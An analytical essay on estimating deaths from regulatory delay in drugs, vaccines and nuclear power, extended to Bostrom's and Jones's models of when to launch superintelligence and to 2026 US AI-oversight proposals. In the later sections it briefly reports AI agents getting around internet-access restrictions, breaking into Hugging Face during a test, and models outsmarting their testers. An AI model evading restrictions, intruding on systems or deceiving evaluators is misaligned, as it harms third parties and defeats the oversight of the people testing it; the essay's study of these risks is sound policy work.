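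Judging a past decision by evidence that came later inflates the death toll, sometimes greatly. Gieringer made two counts for the beta-blocker timolol, using an FDA estimate that it would save 6,500 to 10,000 American heart attack survivors a year, well below the 17,000 a year that The Daily Signal repeats. Counting from the Norwegian trial, published seven months before approval, he got 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Counting from 1974, when small trials first suggested that beta-blockers helped such patients, he got 45,000 to 70,000. The higher count depends on treating early evidence from a few hundred patients as conclusive. The *Wall Street Journal* published a still higher figure on 2 November 1981 in an editorial headed "100,000 Killed", so that famous total is older than both Kazman's article and the approval of timolol.

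Counting necessary testing as delay also raises the toll. Researchers reported on 1 June 2003 that bevacizumab helped people with advanced colorectal cancer, and the FDA approved it nearly nine months later. Stewart and colleagues count the delay from the 1995 patent application and get 2.4 million life-years lost. Counting from the trial result gives about 200,000, even assuming every patient would have taken the drug.

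*Unintended Regulatory Caused Early Death* counts the 20 months in Europe between the trial result and approval. It assumes that a tenth of new patients over that time, or 43,000 people, would have qualified and that each would have lived about four months longer. That comes to roughly 14,000 life-years.

Some testing time is still avoidable. Stewart and colleagues cite studies finding that trials run by publicly funded networks of American hospitals took a median of 26 months to go from first idea to opening, through 370 to 500 steps. They propose, among other things, letting a hospital join a trial as soon as it finds a suitable patient, if an accredited ethics board elsewhere has already approved the trial. If reforms halved that time, a typical drug would arrive 13 months sooner. At Ontario's 24% uptake, that would gain about 21,000 life-years worldwide per drug, about a fiftieth of their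 headline figure. The lower figure is a much better estimate of what reform could achieve, though still too high for countries that can't afford the drugs.

The newest totals also do not separate testing from review. Committee to Unleash Prosperity's *Trump Can Win the Race to Cure Deadly Diseases* quotes an estimate by Tomas Philipson, who also led the study of user fees, that speeding up development by one to six years would be worth $10 trillion to $49 trillion. Fox Business' *The overlooked reason why new drugs take so long* reports this as the gain from cutting a year from the FDA's "drug review process". The median standard review lasts 12 months, so cutting a year from it would leave no time for review.

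Ignoring substitutes usually inflates the toll too. Between 2010 and 2012 the FDA approved four drugs for advanced prostate cancer. Stewart and colleagues' total includes the gain from each drug for all 307,500 men who die of the disease in a year. Two of the drugs, abiraterone and enzalutamide, both block the hormone signals that make the tumour grow, and a man whose cancer is resistant to one usually gets little from the other, so the total counts much of their benefit twice.

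### Failed drugs and missing drugs

Stewart and colleagues chose only successful trials. Their list includes bevacizumab for colorectal, lung and cervical cancer but not for breast cancer. The FDA approved it for breast cancer in 2008 because it slowed tumours, then revoked that approval in 2011 after further trials found serious side effects and no gain in survival. A quicker system would also have brought failed treatments like this one to patients sooner, so leaving them out overstates the harm of delay.

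Stewart and colleagues reply that faster testing would also expose useless drugs sooner, and that trials of useless drugs compete with trials of good ones for patients. This is a sound argument for faster trials, but it doesn't justify a death toll that counts only the drugs that worked.

Nearly every toll also leaves out drugs that companies never developed, which makes it too low. A patent normally lasts 20 years from the application, so a company that needs ten years to show that patients live longer has little time left to profit. Econlib quotes an estimate by the economist Eric Budish and colleagues, who compared blood cancers, where researchers can often use surrogate endpoints, with other cancers, where trials usually take longer. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 life-years because the longer waits had led companies to invest too little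 in slow-to-test treatments.

Budish and colleagues call this figure rough at best, but its size matters. Bringing all 27 of Stewart's drug uses forward by a year would produce a one-time gain of about 240,000 life-years in North America, even if every patient took them, while the loss from missing drugs recurs with each year's new patients. Accepting surrogates more widely would recover some of that loss, but it would also lead to more approvals like that of bevacizumab for breast cancer.

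### Who caused the wait

Oxaliplatin, a chemotherapy drug for colorectal cancer, accounts for 6.1 million of the 31.5 million life-years in Stewart's total. The estimate counts the 23 years from the first published report in 1980 to an FDA approval in 2004, but the FDA was responsible for few of them. The Swiss company Debiopharm took up the drug only in 1989, and France approved it in 1996. The FDA had already approved it in 2002 for patients whose first treatment had failed.

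Companies also cause delay after they apply. *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* examined 302 new drug applications that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. The FDA approved half of them at the first attempt and another 71 later, after a median delay of 435 days. In some cases the company had not established the right dose or had chosen a poor measure of benefit. Blaming the FDA for all 435 days assumes that it should have approved those applications as first submitted.

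Health services and insurers cause further delay after a drug is approved. *Unequal Access to Newly Registered Cancer Drugs* (Uyl-de Groot, Heine and colleagues, 2020) followed 12 drugs in 28 European countries. Approval came an average of 242 days later than in the United States. Most of these countries shared one regulator, but how soon patients got the drugs after approval varied widely from country to country.

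These patients are victims of delay whoever caused it, so the total may be right. But the share blamed on the regulator is too high, and so is any forecast of what faster approval would achieve.

### Lives, life-years and dollars

Confusing deaths with life-years can push a toll either way, but it usually makes delay sound deadlier. Philipson, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Economic Value of Eliminating Cancer*, estimate that ending cancer deaths in the United States for 35 years would prevent 30.7 million deaths and save 380 million life-years, about 12 years per person. At that rate, the 79,920 life-years in Stewart's median case equal about 6,400 prevented deaths. But most of the drugs in Stewart's estimate give many dying patients a few more months each rather than preventing deaths, so a headline about lives lost would mislead readers.

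Peltzman's work has also been cited as evidence about deaths, although his 1973 study measured the loss in dollars. Truth on the Market's *A Brief History of the US Drug Approval Process* (2023) quotes him as concluding that the efficacy requirement ended up "promoting much more sickness and death than it prevented". *Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It* cites the 1973 study first among its evidence that delay kills.

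### What trials teach, and rare disasters

Estimates of deaths from regulatory delay make caution look more harmful than it is because they leave out the value of the knowledge that testing produces, which doctors use for decades. Asimov Press' *Why the FDA Is Slow to Remove Drugs* describes the case of oral phenylephrine, a decongestant that went on sale in 1938, long before the efficacy requirement. In 2023, after people had been buying it for 85 years, the FDA's advisers agreed unanimously that it doesn't work when swallowed. Craven (2025), in *Experts warn against decoupling safety and effectiveness from FDA approval*, reports that critics of a recent proposal to drop the efficacy standard therefore argue that it would be "robbing patients and clinicians of the evidence" they need.

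Rare disasters are just as easy to miss, and leaving them out also makes caution look more harmful on balance than it is. Gieringer's average depends almost entirely on three events, and he wrote that drug accidents in the early 1980s looked insignificant by comparison. Vioxx went on sale fourteen years later and, on David Graham's estimates, killed five to seven times as many people as all the accidents on Gieringer's worldwide list for thirty years. The FDA had approved Vioxx, so American caution did not prevent these deaths. But they show that a thirty-year record is too short to estimate how bad the next accident could be.

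### The eight cases side by side

The table gives the estimates that seem most defensible for each case. In the sixth column, "strong" means good evidence shows what would have happened had the decision been different, and "weak" means the answer depends mostly on a model. Reversibility in the last column refers to the decision, since no death can be reversed.

| Case | What was held back | For how long | Estimated cost of waiting | Harm avoided by waiting | Counterfactual | Could a mistake be reversed? |
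|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thalidomide | A sedative | 18 months, until the company gave up | No known deaths | 2,000–3,500 damaged children per year of sales | Medium: the number of users is a guess | Sales could stop, but the birth defects were permanent |
| The 1962 law | 13–25 new drugs a year | Often for good | About $400 million a year in 1970 | At most $100–150 million a year of waste | Weak | The law could change, but companies had dropped the drugs |
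| Beta-blockers after heart attacks | A new use for existing drugs | 8 months to 5 years | 1,000–21,000 deaths | Little, beyond practolol's injuries | Medium: the start date is disputed | Yes, by approving them |
| HIV protease inhibitors | Almost nothing: indinavir's review took 6 weeks | 4.5 months more at the earlier pace | Up to 10,000 deaths, which fast review prevented | None known | Strong | Yes, though later drugs took years to remove |
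| User fees | New drugs in general | About 17 months more before the fees | Money worth 140,000–310,000 life-years | 40,000–200,000 life-years for Vioxx alone | Weak | Yes, but Vioxx stayed on sale for 5 years |
| COVID-19 vaccines | The first two vaccines | 2–3 weeks | 17,000–26,000 deaths, if supply had allowed | None found | Strong on dates, medium on supply | Yes, within days |
| Malaria vaccine | RTS,S | 6 years | 8,000–63,000 deaths | None, as it turned out | Medium: strong on the vaccine's effect, weak on supply | Yes, but detecting the harm took 2 years |
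| Nuclear power in Germany | Working reactors | Permanently, from 2011 | Up to 1,100 deaths a year | A 1% chance, or less, of a major accident | Medium | Rarely, once demolition starts |

Adding up these rows would not give a valid total, because the units differ and some of the cases overlap. For example, the FDA reviewed the protease inhibitors under the user-fee deadlines. The rows are also not enough to tell whether caution usually does more harm than good. Writers remember these cases because something went badly wrong or unusually well, and nobody has estimated the effects of delay for most of the drugs regulators have delayed.

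## Estimates of what delaying advanced AI would cost

The tolls of delaying drugs, vaccines and reactors mostly concern products that had already been built and tested. The AI systems whose delay people now debate don't exist yet, so any estimate of the toll has to assume what they would do as well as when they would have arrived. The fullest attempt is a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which asks how soon people now alive should want a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Nick Bostrom is a philosopher whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to spread the fear that AI could wipe out humanity.

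Bostrom begins with the fact that 170,000 people die each day. An aligned superintelligence, one that does what its makers intend, might cure diseases and reverse ageing, while a misaligned one might kill everyone. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must choose between a dangerous operation and a slower death without it. He rejects the comparison with Russian roulette because a person can stay safe by refusing to play, whereas people would still die if they declined superintelligence.

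### When a launch lengthens lives

The simplest model allows two choices, launching now or never. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is 73 and the median age is a little over 30. With it, Bostrom assumes that medicine would hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07%. Someone with that risk every year would live another 1/0.0007 years on average, or about 1,400. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

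(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The 97% limit depends almost entirely on the assumption that superintelligence would give people 1,400 years of life. If it gave them 60 years instead, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. The limit also falls if people care less about the distant future: discounting future years at 3% a year shrinks the 1,400 years to about 33 and the 40 years to about 18, which lowers the limit to 44%. With both the 60-year figure and discounting, the limit is 15%. Bostrom also considers that life after a successful launch might be better as well as longer. If each year were twice as good, the limit with 1,400 years and 3% discounting would rise to 72%. There are no data on most of these inputs.

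### How long to wait

In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk while people wait. If the launch comes after t years, the average person can expect this many more years of life:

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

The part before the plus sign is the time people live before the launch. In the rest, e^(−m₀t) is the share of people who survive until the launch, the bracket is the chance that the launch doesn't kill them, and 1/m₁ is the 1,400 years they then gain. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch and m₁ after it, p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, and r is the speed at which research reduces it. The best waiting time is

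t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number.

If the risk is 20% today and research cuts it by a tenth each year (r of about 0.105), the formula gives a wait of eight months. If the risk is 50% today, the wait is 9.4 years. In both cases the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%. At that point, another year of research would cut the risk by about 2 percentage points, but about 2.5% of people would die during that year, and four-fifths of them would have survived a launch, so the gain and the loss cancel out. Launching at 18.6% would still kill an expected 1.5 billion people.

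These are some of the best waiting times in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, with and without discounting:

| Yearly fall in risk | 20% risk today | 50% risk today | 80% risk today | 20%, discounted at 3% | 50%, discounted at 3% | 80%, discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Never | Never |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | Launch now | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
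| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon finishes the job, and without discounting they are also short when research is very slow, because waiting achieves little. Discounting makes the 1,400-year prize less valuable, so it usually lengthens the wait, sometimes by decades. (One entry in the paper appears to be a misprint. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, the table gives 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.)

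### The death rate in the appendix

The appendix sets the death rate before the launch at 1/40, or 2.5% a year. That rate is consistent with an average of 40 years left to live, but it would mean 205 million deaths a year among the world's 8.2 billion people. At 170,000 deaths a day, the total is 62 million a year, or 0.76%. Bostrom's model spreads deaths evenly over time, whereas most people now alive are young and will die decades from now.

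The simplification doesn't affect the 97% limit, which compares whole lifetimes, but it makes a short delay look more than three times as deadly as it would be. With a death rate of 0.76%, the best time to launch in the example is when the risk has fallen to about 6%, rather than 18.6%. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait grows from eight months to about 11 years, or a little less because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age. If the risk halves each year, the wait grows from 2.6 years to 4.3. Bostrom's own method, with the number of deaths he starts from, therefore supports considerably longer waits than his tables show.

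### Building fast and pausing before release

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study the finished system and use it to help them, and then to slow down as they run out of easy problems. In his examples, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first 0.3 years after the system is ready, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for the five years after that, and 2% a year from then on.

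At these rates, a pause of 1.3 years between building the system and releasing it cuts the risk by 48%, while five years of research before the system exists, lowering the risk by 10% a year, cuts it by only 41%. In the model, it is therefore usually better to build quickly and pause late, which Bostrom calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the system would normally be ready in five years and the risk today is 20%, the best plan is to build it at once, pause for 1.3 years and release it 3.7 years early. If nobody can build the system faster, the best pause is about four months.

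This advice follows from the rates that Bostrom chose. Engineers plausibly learn more from a finished machine than from theory, but nobody has measured how much more, and the case for hurrying would weaken if the burst of progress were smaller. The 2.5% death rate also shortens these pauses.

A further version of the model adds safety tests. The developer doesn't know the system's risk, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to that risk. The tests can expose very risky systems but do little to distinguish between tolerable ones, since a system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten. Under the best policy, the developer doesn't set a release date in advance, but releases the system soon if it keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. Bostrom notes that the tests are of little use unless decision-makers are willing to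 act on the results.

To pause late on its own, a developer also needs a large enough lead over its rivals. Bostrom writes that it is unclear who leads the race and that any lead is "a small number of months". Such a lead could cover the four-month pause but probably not the 1.3 years, so a longer pause would need an agreement between rivals or government action.

### A break-even sum

A simpler calculation counts the lives lost to a year's delay without estimating how long people would live afterwards. If superintelligence would prevent every death, a year's delay would lead to the deaths of at most 62 million people, or 0.76% of everyone alive. The delay would therefore save lives on balance if it reduced the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.76 percentage points, for example from 10% to 9.2%.

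Superintelligence would be unlikely to prevent every death. If it prevented a tenth of them, a year's delay would lead to 6.2 million deaths and the threshold would be 0.08 percentage points. Counting life-years instead of lives can lower the threshold further. Most people who die in a given year are old, and a cure that didn't reverse ageing might give each of them ten more years, whereas the average person would lose 40 if everyone died. On those figures, the threshold falls from 0.08 to about 0.02 percentage points.

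As with misoprostol, slow uptake after launch would not reduce the cost of delay, which depends on the level of benefit AI eventually reaches.

Whether a year of delay would reduce the risk by 0.76 percentage points depends on how large the risk is and how fast research reduces it. If research removes 10% of the risk each year, the risk has to be above 7.6%, and if it removes only 1%, the risk has to be above 76%. People who think the risk is small, or that researchers would learn little from more time, can therefore reject a delay even if they value lives the same way as those who want one.

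The result changes greatly if it includes people not yet born. In 2013 Bostrom argued that cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point was worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. By that reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by about 0.6 millionths of a percentage point. That is more than a million times lower than the threshold for people now alive, so the result depends more on whom it counts than on any other assumption.

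### Objections

Bostrom leaves future people out of the 2026 paper and says he might analyse their interests later. In *Full speed ahead!*, Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, finds this evasive. He thinks the paper amounts to a case for rushing that Bostrom can disown by pointing to its narrow scope. Bostrom does state plainly in the paper that the calculations don't by themselves support any policy. He also told critics online that he does not fully endorse a view that counts only existing people, and was examining it as one part of a more complicated ethics. But the abstract's comparison with surgery is much easier to remember than these caveats.

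Häggström's objection about preferences is stronger. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He cites no survey, but the settings in Bostrom's model support his doubt. Bostrom allows for people's reluctance to gamble by making each extra year of life worth slightly less than the one before. At his middle setting, someone would accept a 40% chance of dying today for a 60% chance of doubling their remaining life, counted in discounted years. Very few people would take that bet, and Bostrom says the same of a similar coin flip.

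Many people also care whether humanity continues after they die. One online commenter on the paper suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for future generations. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth a year, this assumption extends the wait from eight months to about 11 years, even with the 2.5% death rate, and lowers the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

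Häggström would also require consent from at least "a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone launches a superintelligence. Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. But a delay also exposes people to a danger they haven't agreed to, and a majority vote could override those with the most to lose by waiting. Bostrom argues that the old, the ill and the poor have reason to want an earlier launch than healthy, well-off people do. Some of them would surely disagree, perhaps for their grandchildren's sake.

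Online readers raised other difficulties:

- The 97% rule gives the same answer whether a launch has a 97% chance of killing everyone or is certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years. Most people would find the second bargain monstrous.
- The models treat death as the worst outcome, but a few people in control of a superintelligence could enslave or torture the rest.
- The models assume that every survivor benefits, although patients have often waited years for medicines that regulators had already approved.
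- Medicine might extend life without superintelligence, which would make waiting much cheaper.

Bostrom accepts that medical progress would change the answer. He calculates that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, waiting 50 years would lead to fewer deaths than waiting ten years does now. But he doesn't estimate how likely this is, and in his tables he mostly assumes that it won't happen, which favours an early launch.

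### Charles Jones's models

The economist Charles Jones starts from wealth instead of lifespan. In a 2024 paper, "The A.I. Dilemma", he imagines an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries the same small risk of extinction every year, and asks how long people should keep running it. The answer depends on how much they value a year of life compared with what they spend in a year:

keep running the AI while growth per year > yearly risk × value of a year of life

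Suppose AI brings growth of 10% a year and a 1% risk of death, and a year of life is worth six times a year's spending. The 10% gain exceeds the expected loss of 6%, so people should run the AI. As they grow richer, extra spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's spending, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

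How long people should run the AI depends on how quickly extra wealth stops adding to their satisfaction. If every doubling of spending adds the same amount of satisfaction, they should run it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off somewhat faster, they should stop after about four and a half years, with a total risk of about 4%. Bostrom reports that Jones found this sensitivity throughout, and that people should tolerate much more risk if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life don't lose their value as quickly as extra purchases do.

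Jones and Bostrom agree that making already comfortable people richer would not justify exposing them to much risk from AI, and that a large gamble would be justified only if AI extended their lives.

Other economic models give different results. Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could make people safer in the long run, because rich societies spend more on safety and get through the dangerous period sooner. Jones's earlier work implies that rich societies may prefer to slow down, for much the same reason.

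### The case for slowing down

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, want a worldwide ban on building one. Bostrom's model doesn't necessarily support a very long ban, even at a 99% risk. It gives a delay of 35.5 years if research cuts the risk by 1% a year, 15.9 years at 10% and 4.9 years at 50%. In the model, never launching is best only if research makes no progress. Those who want to wait longer have to argue that safety research is very slow or that future generations count.

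Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a delay could also backfire, including development moving to less careful countries or to the military, and companies stockpiling chips and methods that produce a sudden jump when a pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent, as some nuclear bans did. If a year's pause cuts the risk by 2 points when it works and raises it by 2 points when it backfires, it has to work about 69% of the time to clear the 0.76-point threshold. Bostrom is least worried about a leading company using up its lead by pausing, because that pause ends when a rival catches up.

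Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote in an essay from early 2026 that "we have no time to lose". Häggström quotes the line as evidence that Amodei wanted to race ahead, though it could equally refer to preparing for the dangers the essay describes. In September, in "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei called for companies and governments to coordinate on slower progress, and asked for "an extra year or two". By the break-even calculation, that delay would mean at most 62 to 124 million deaths that AI could have prevented, and would be worth it if it cut the risk of universal death by 0.8 to 1.5 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of deaths, these figures fall to 6 to 12 million deaths and 0.08 to 0.15 percentage points.

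Some companies had already paused some of their work. OpenAI announced in August that it had stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, after one of its agents got around restrictions on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause most work with its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October.

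Nobody seems to have published an estimate of the harm from these pauses. It depends on how much they delay the first AI system capable of transforming medicine. A delay of one day would cause at most 170,000 deaths, and the pauses would then have been worth it if they cut the risk of everyone dying by more than 0.002 percentage points. Multiplying 14 days by 170,000 deaths a day gives 2.4 million, or 240,000 if AI would prevent a tenth of deaths. This is a poor estimate because it assumes that two weeks without some training at one company delayed the whole field by two weeks, when other companies carried on and OpenAI could make up some of the time later.

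## Where the drug and energy record applies to advanced AI and where it does not

Opponents of AI licensing have begun to use the FDA's record as evidence. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that requiring approval before AI models are released would expand the "invisible graveyard" of people who died waiting for drugs to include victims of delay in every part of the economy. The essay was a response to a suggestion from inside the White House, and the same writers had already opposed an "FDA for algorithms" in 2023.

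### The proposal for drug-style approval

In the spring of 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration might allow the release of advanced AI models only once they were "proven safe", "just like an FDA drug". Anthropic had alarmed officials in April with Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company restricted access to it. An early draft of the AI executive order would have made government testing compulsory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*.

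The draft order that reached President Trump in May was voluntary and asked companies for 90 days' access to new models before launch. He called off the signing about an hour beforehand, saying he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China (Görgen 2026, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*). The order he signed on 2 June cut the period to a maximum of 30 days. It also ruled out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (Prairie Public 2026, *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*). David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could comply without delaying releases (CyberScoop, *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*).

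Approval then returned informally. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which organisations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the government approved releases. The administration finished its testing rules in August but had not published them by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as "de facto" licensing.

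In December Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, which would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet* that it would in effect write the administration's current practice into law. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but their 56 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*) are too few to override a veto.

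Anthropic has circulated a much weaker draft bill. Under it, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and only by persuading a federal judge (Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026)). These proposals differ most in what happens when the government does nothing:

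| Rule | What the government can do | If it does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 drug law | Object within 60 days, or 180 with an extension | The drug goes on sale |
| 1962 drug law | Approve or refuse | The drug stays off the market |
| June 2026 AI order | Test the model for up to 30 days, if the company agrees | The company releases the model |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Ask a judge to halt the model | The company releases the model |
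| MONITOR Act | Approve or refuse | The company can't release the model |

Only the MONITOR Act copies the modern FDA system, in which a slow or understaffed agency delays products by falling behind. The June order is closer to the rule under which Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, but it is weaker, because that rule let the FDA object and the order includes no such power.

### The argument from the FDA's victims

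An AI regulator would face the same pressure as the FDA, because the public would blame it for a dangerous model it allowed but not for the deaths caused by holding back a useful one. According to the essay, delaying an AI model could do even more harm than delaying a drug, because the same model serves the whole economy and companies often replace models within 10 to 15 months. A ten-month review, the FDA's standard target, would take up at least two-thirds of that time, while a 30-day review would take up 7% to 10%.

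Their claim that the beta-blocker delays led to thousands of deaths a year is sound, since defensible estimates for heart attack survivors range from about 1,700 to 4,200. Their account of AIDS is weaker, because deaths kept rising while the FDA was approving HIV drugs in six months or less. They also say a drug takes 10 to 15 years to develop, but most of that time is laboratory work and testing rather than review.

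The claim about blame fits AI less well than it fits drugs. Kazman thought drug companies were too dependent on the FDA to complain about it, but AI companies are less timid. Görgen cites reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sacks each spoke to Trump in the hours before he dropped the May order. Future patients are as silent about AI as they were about drugs, but powerful companies share their interest in speed. A serious accident could shift the politics toward regulation, much as the thalidomide disaster revived a drug bill that was struggling in Congress.

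### Other lessons from the FDA

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, takes no position on whether AI needs its own agency. In its *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024), Sarah Myers West, Amba Kak and their colleagues value the FDA mainly for the knowledge it forces companies to produce. They note that the FDA has the most power before a drug goes on sale, and that its recalls have a poorer record. They think its methods suit particular uses of AI, such as reading X-rays, where someone can test whether the product works. The methods are harder to apply to the underlying general-purpose model, because nobody can list in advance everything that could go wrong.

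Daniel Carpenter, who studied the FDA's deadlines, reached a similar view with Carson Ezell in their 2024 paper "An FDA for AI?". They found that simple drug-style approval would suit the most advanced models poorly. A regulator would struggle to define the product, estimate the probability of its harms and track the many companies that adapt it, and the harms could spread from one place to another. Carpenter and Ezell hoped that better testing and experience with milder rules would solve some of these problems. *Certified Safe* (2024) favours approval more, but also recommends preparatory steps before any government tries it.

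The current American arrangement lacks much of what these writers admire in the FDA. Görgen notes that the FDA publishes its evaluations and that companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas the May draft assigned classified testing to the National Security Agency. Secret tests may stop a dangerous release, but they don't give doctors, buyers or other researchers the knowledge that offsets some of the cost of drug trials. The Cato Institute's *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* adds that officials can in practice block or withdraw a model without published rules, a power they could use against companies they dislike.

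### Mistakes nobody can take back

Merck could withdraw Vioxx, although it took five years to do so. Whether a product can be withdrawn can determine whether it is better to test it first. Suppose a new product has a 90% chance of saving 1,000 people a year and a 10% chance of killing 5,000 a year, and a year of testing would show which. If its maker could withdraw it after a year, releasing it at once would be better, because the expected gain in that year is 900 − 500 = 400 lives. If nobody could withdraw it and it kept killing people for 30 years, the expected loss would be 10% × 5,000 × 30 = 15,000 lives. Testing it for a year would then be much better, even though the delay would mean an expected 900 fewer people saved.

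Most AI products can be withdrawn, as Vioxx was, because companies run them on their own computers and can switch them off. Anthropic had two versions of Mythos shut down in 2026. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and no one can recall downloaded copies. Ramkumar (2026) reports in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that the August rules exempt such models if American companies make them. The review therefore does not cover these releases, which are the hardest to reverse, though the models are usually less capable than the best closed ones.

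A system that escaped its developer's control might be impossible to withdraw. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown. It covers systems offered to customers and excludes incidents during structured testing. Yet the breach that preceded the bill, in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, began in a test of an unreleased model (Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026)).

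Approval before sale would not have prevented that breach, just as it did not protect the Americans who took thalidomide as an experimental drug. The testing rules in the 1962 reform were what helped in the thalidomide case. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, comes closest to those rules because it would have government evaluators test models before a company used them, even internally.

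### Benefits that are still forecasts

Critics of regulatory delay who said beta-blockers would save heart attack survivors could eventually cite a Norwegian trial, and British doctors were already prescribing the drugs for other conditions. By contrast, no country has the AI systems that people propose to defer. The AI Now Institute wrote in 2024 that clear evidence of AI's specific benefits was lacking. Models have improved greatly since then, but what the next ones will do for patients is still a guess. Drug companies make similar guesses about every compound that enters human trials, and most fail.

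Several benefits the essay lists, such as reading scans and matching patients to trials, don't depend on the newest model. Existing systems would stay in use during a review, so patients would lose only what the new model added.

Even under the extreme forecast that AI will eventually prevent every death, a 30-day government review of each new model would lead to at most 5.1 million additional deaths. Companies can build the next model while the government tests the current one, so each advance would arrive 30 days late and the delays would not add up. By the break-even calculation used for longer delays, the review would be worthwhile if it cut the risk of everyone dying by 0.06 percentage points.

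### People who never took the drug

Gieringer wanted patients to be free to buy unapproved drugs that carried a warning, and Seliger and Stillman argued that dying people should be able to take the risk. Both positions depend on the risk falling mostly on the person who accepts it. An AI catastrophe could kill people who had never used the system and had opposed its release, so one person's consent isn't enough to justify the risk.

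Nuclear power is a closer comparison to advanced AI than drugs are, because a nuclear accident harms people living nearby. It has still been far safer than coal, but that result depends on the worst accident being limited, and nobody can promise such a limit for a superintelligence.

In Montazerhodjat and Lo's model, the right standard of proof rises with the possible harm. The model sets a pass mark of only 0.6 standard errors for a pancreatic cancer drug. If approving a bad product did 1,000 times as much harm as rejecting a good one, the pass mark would rise to about 3.9. A useless product would then pass by luck only once in 18,000 trials, but a good one would pass only one time in seven. A regulator that has weak tests and faces very large possible harms would therefore reject most good products along with the bad ones, and only a better test would fix this.

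### What a pause would teach

Researchers design a drug trial to answer a question they set beforehand, such as whether fewer patients die on the drug, and the number of patients determines how reliable the answer will be. A pause in AI development has no set question or planned amount of evidence unless someone specifies them. The malaria pilots were useful partly because WHO had agreed in advance which results would end the wait.

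Tests can probably determine whether a model has unusually strong hacking abilities, which is the question in the June order. It is much harder to test whether a very capable system would act against its makers. A drug can't behave differently because it is in a trial, but the Cato Institute notes that some models have already outsmarted the people testing them.

Delaying a model's release can also help when nobody learns anything new about the model. Anthropic's Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in operating systems and web browsers, and each week of restricted access gave software companies a chance to repair them before attackers had the same tool. Drug delays offer little of this benefit, because patients can't do much to prepare for a drug's side effects. The benefit depends on defenders using the time, and it ends when someone else builds a similar model.

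### Rivals

American caution about beta-blockers didn't change the drugs, and Americans could learn from the experience of patients abroad. Delaying AI in one country, however, may change who builds it first and how carefully. Sacks said in May that Chinese and other models would have advanced hacking abilities within six months. If he was right, a 30-day review would use up a sixth of that lead, and a ten-month review would outlast it.

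A review before release doesn't stop a company from training its next model, or the government from using the current one. Limits on training would concede more to foreign competitors. The SAFE AI Act would let a federal agency cap how fast a company's models gain capabilities, but the cap would bind only companies under American law.

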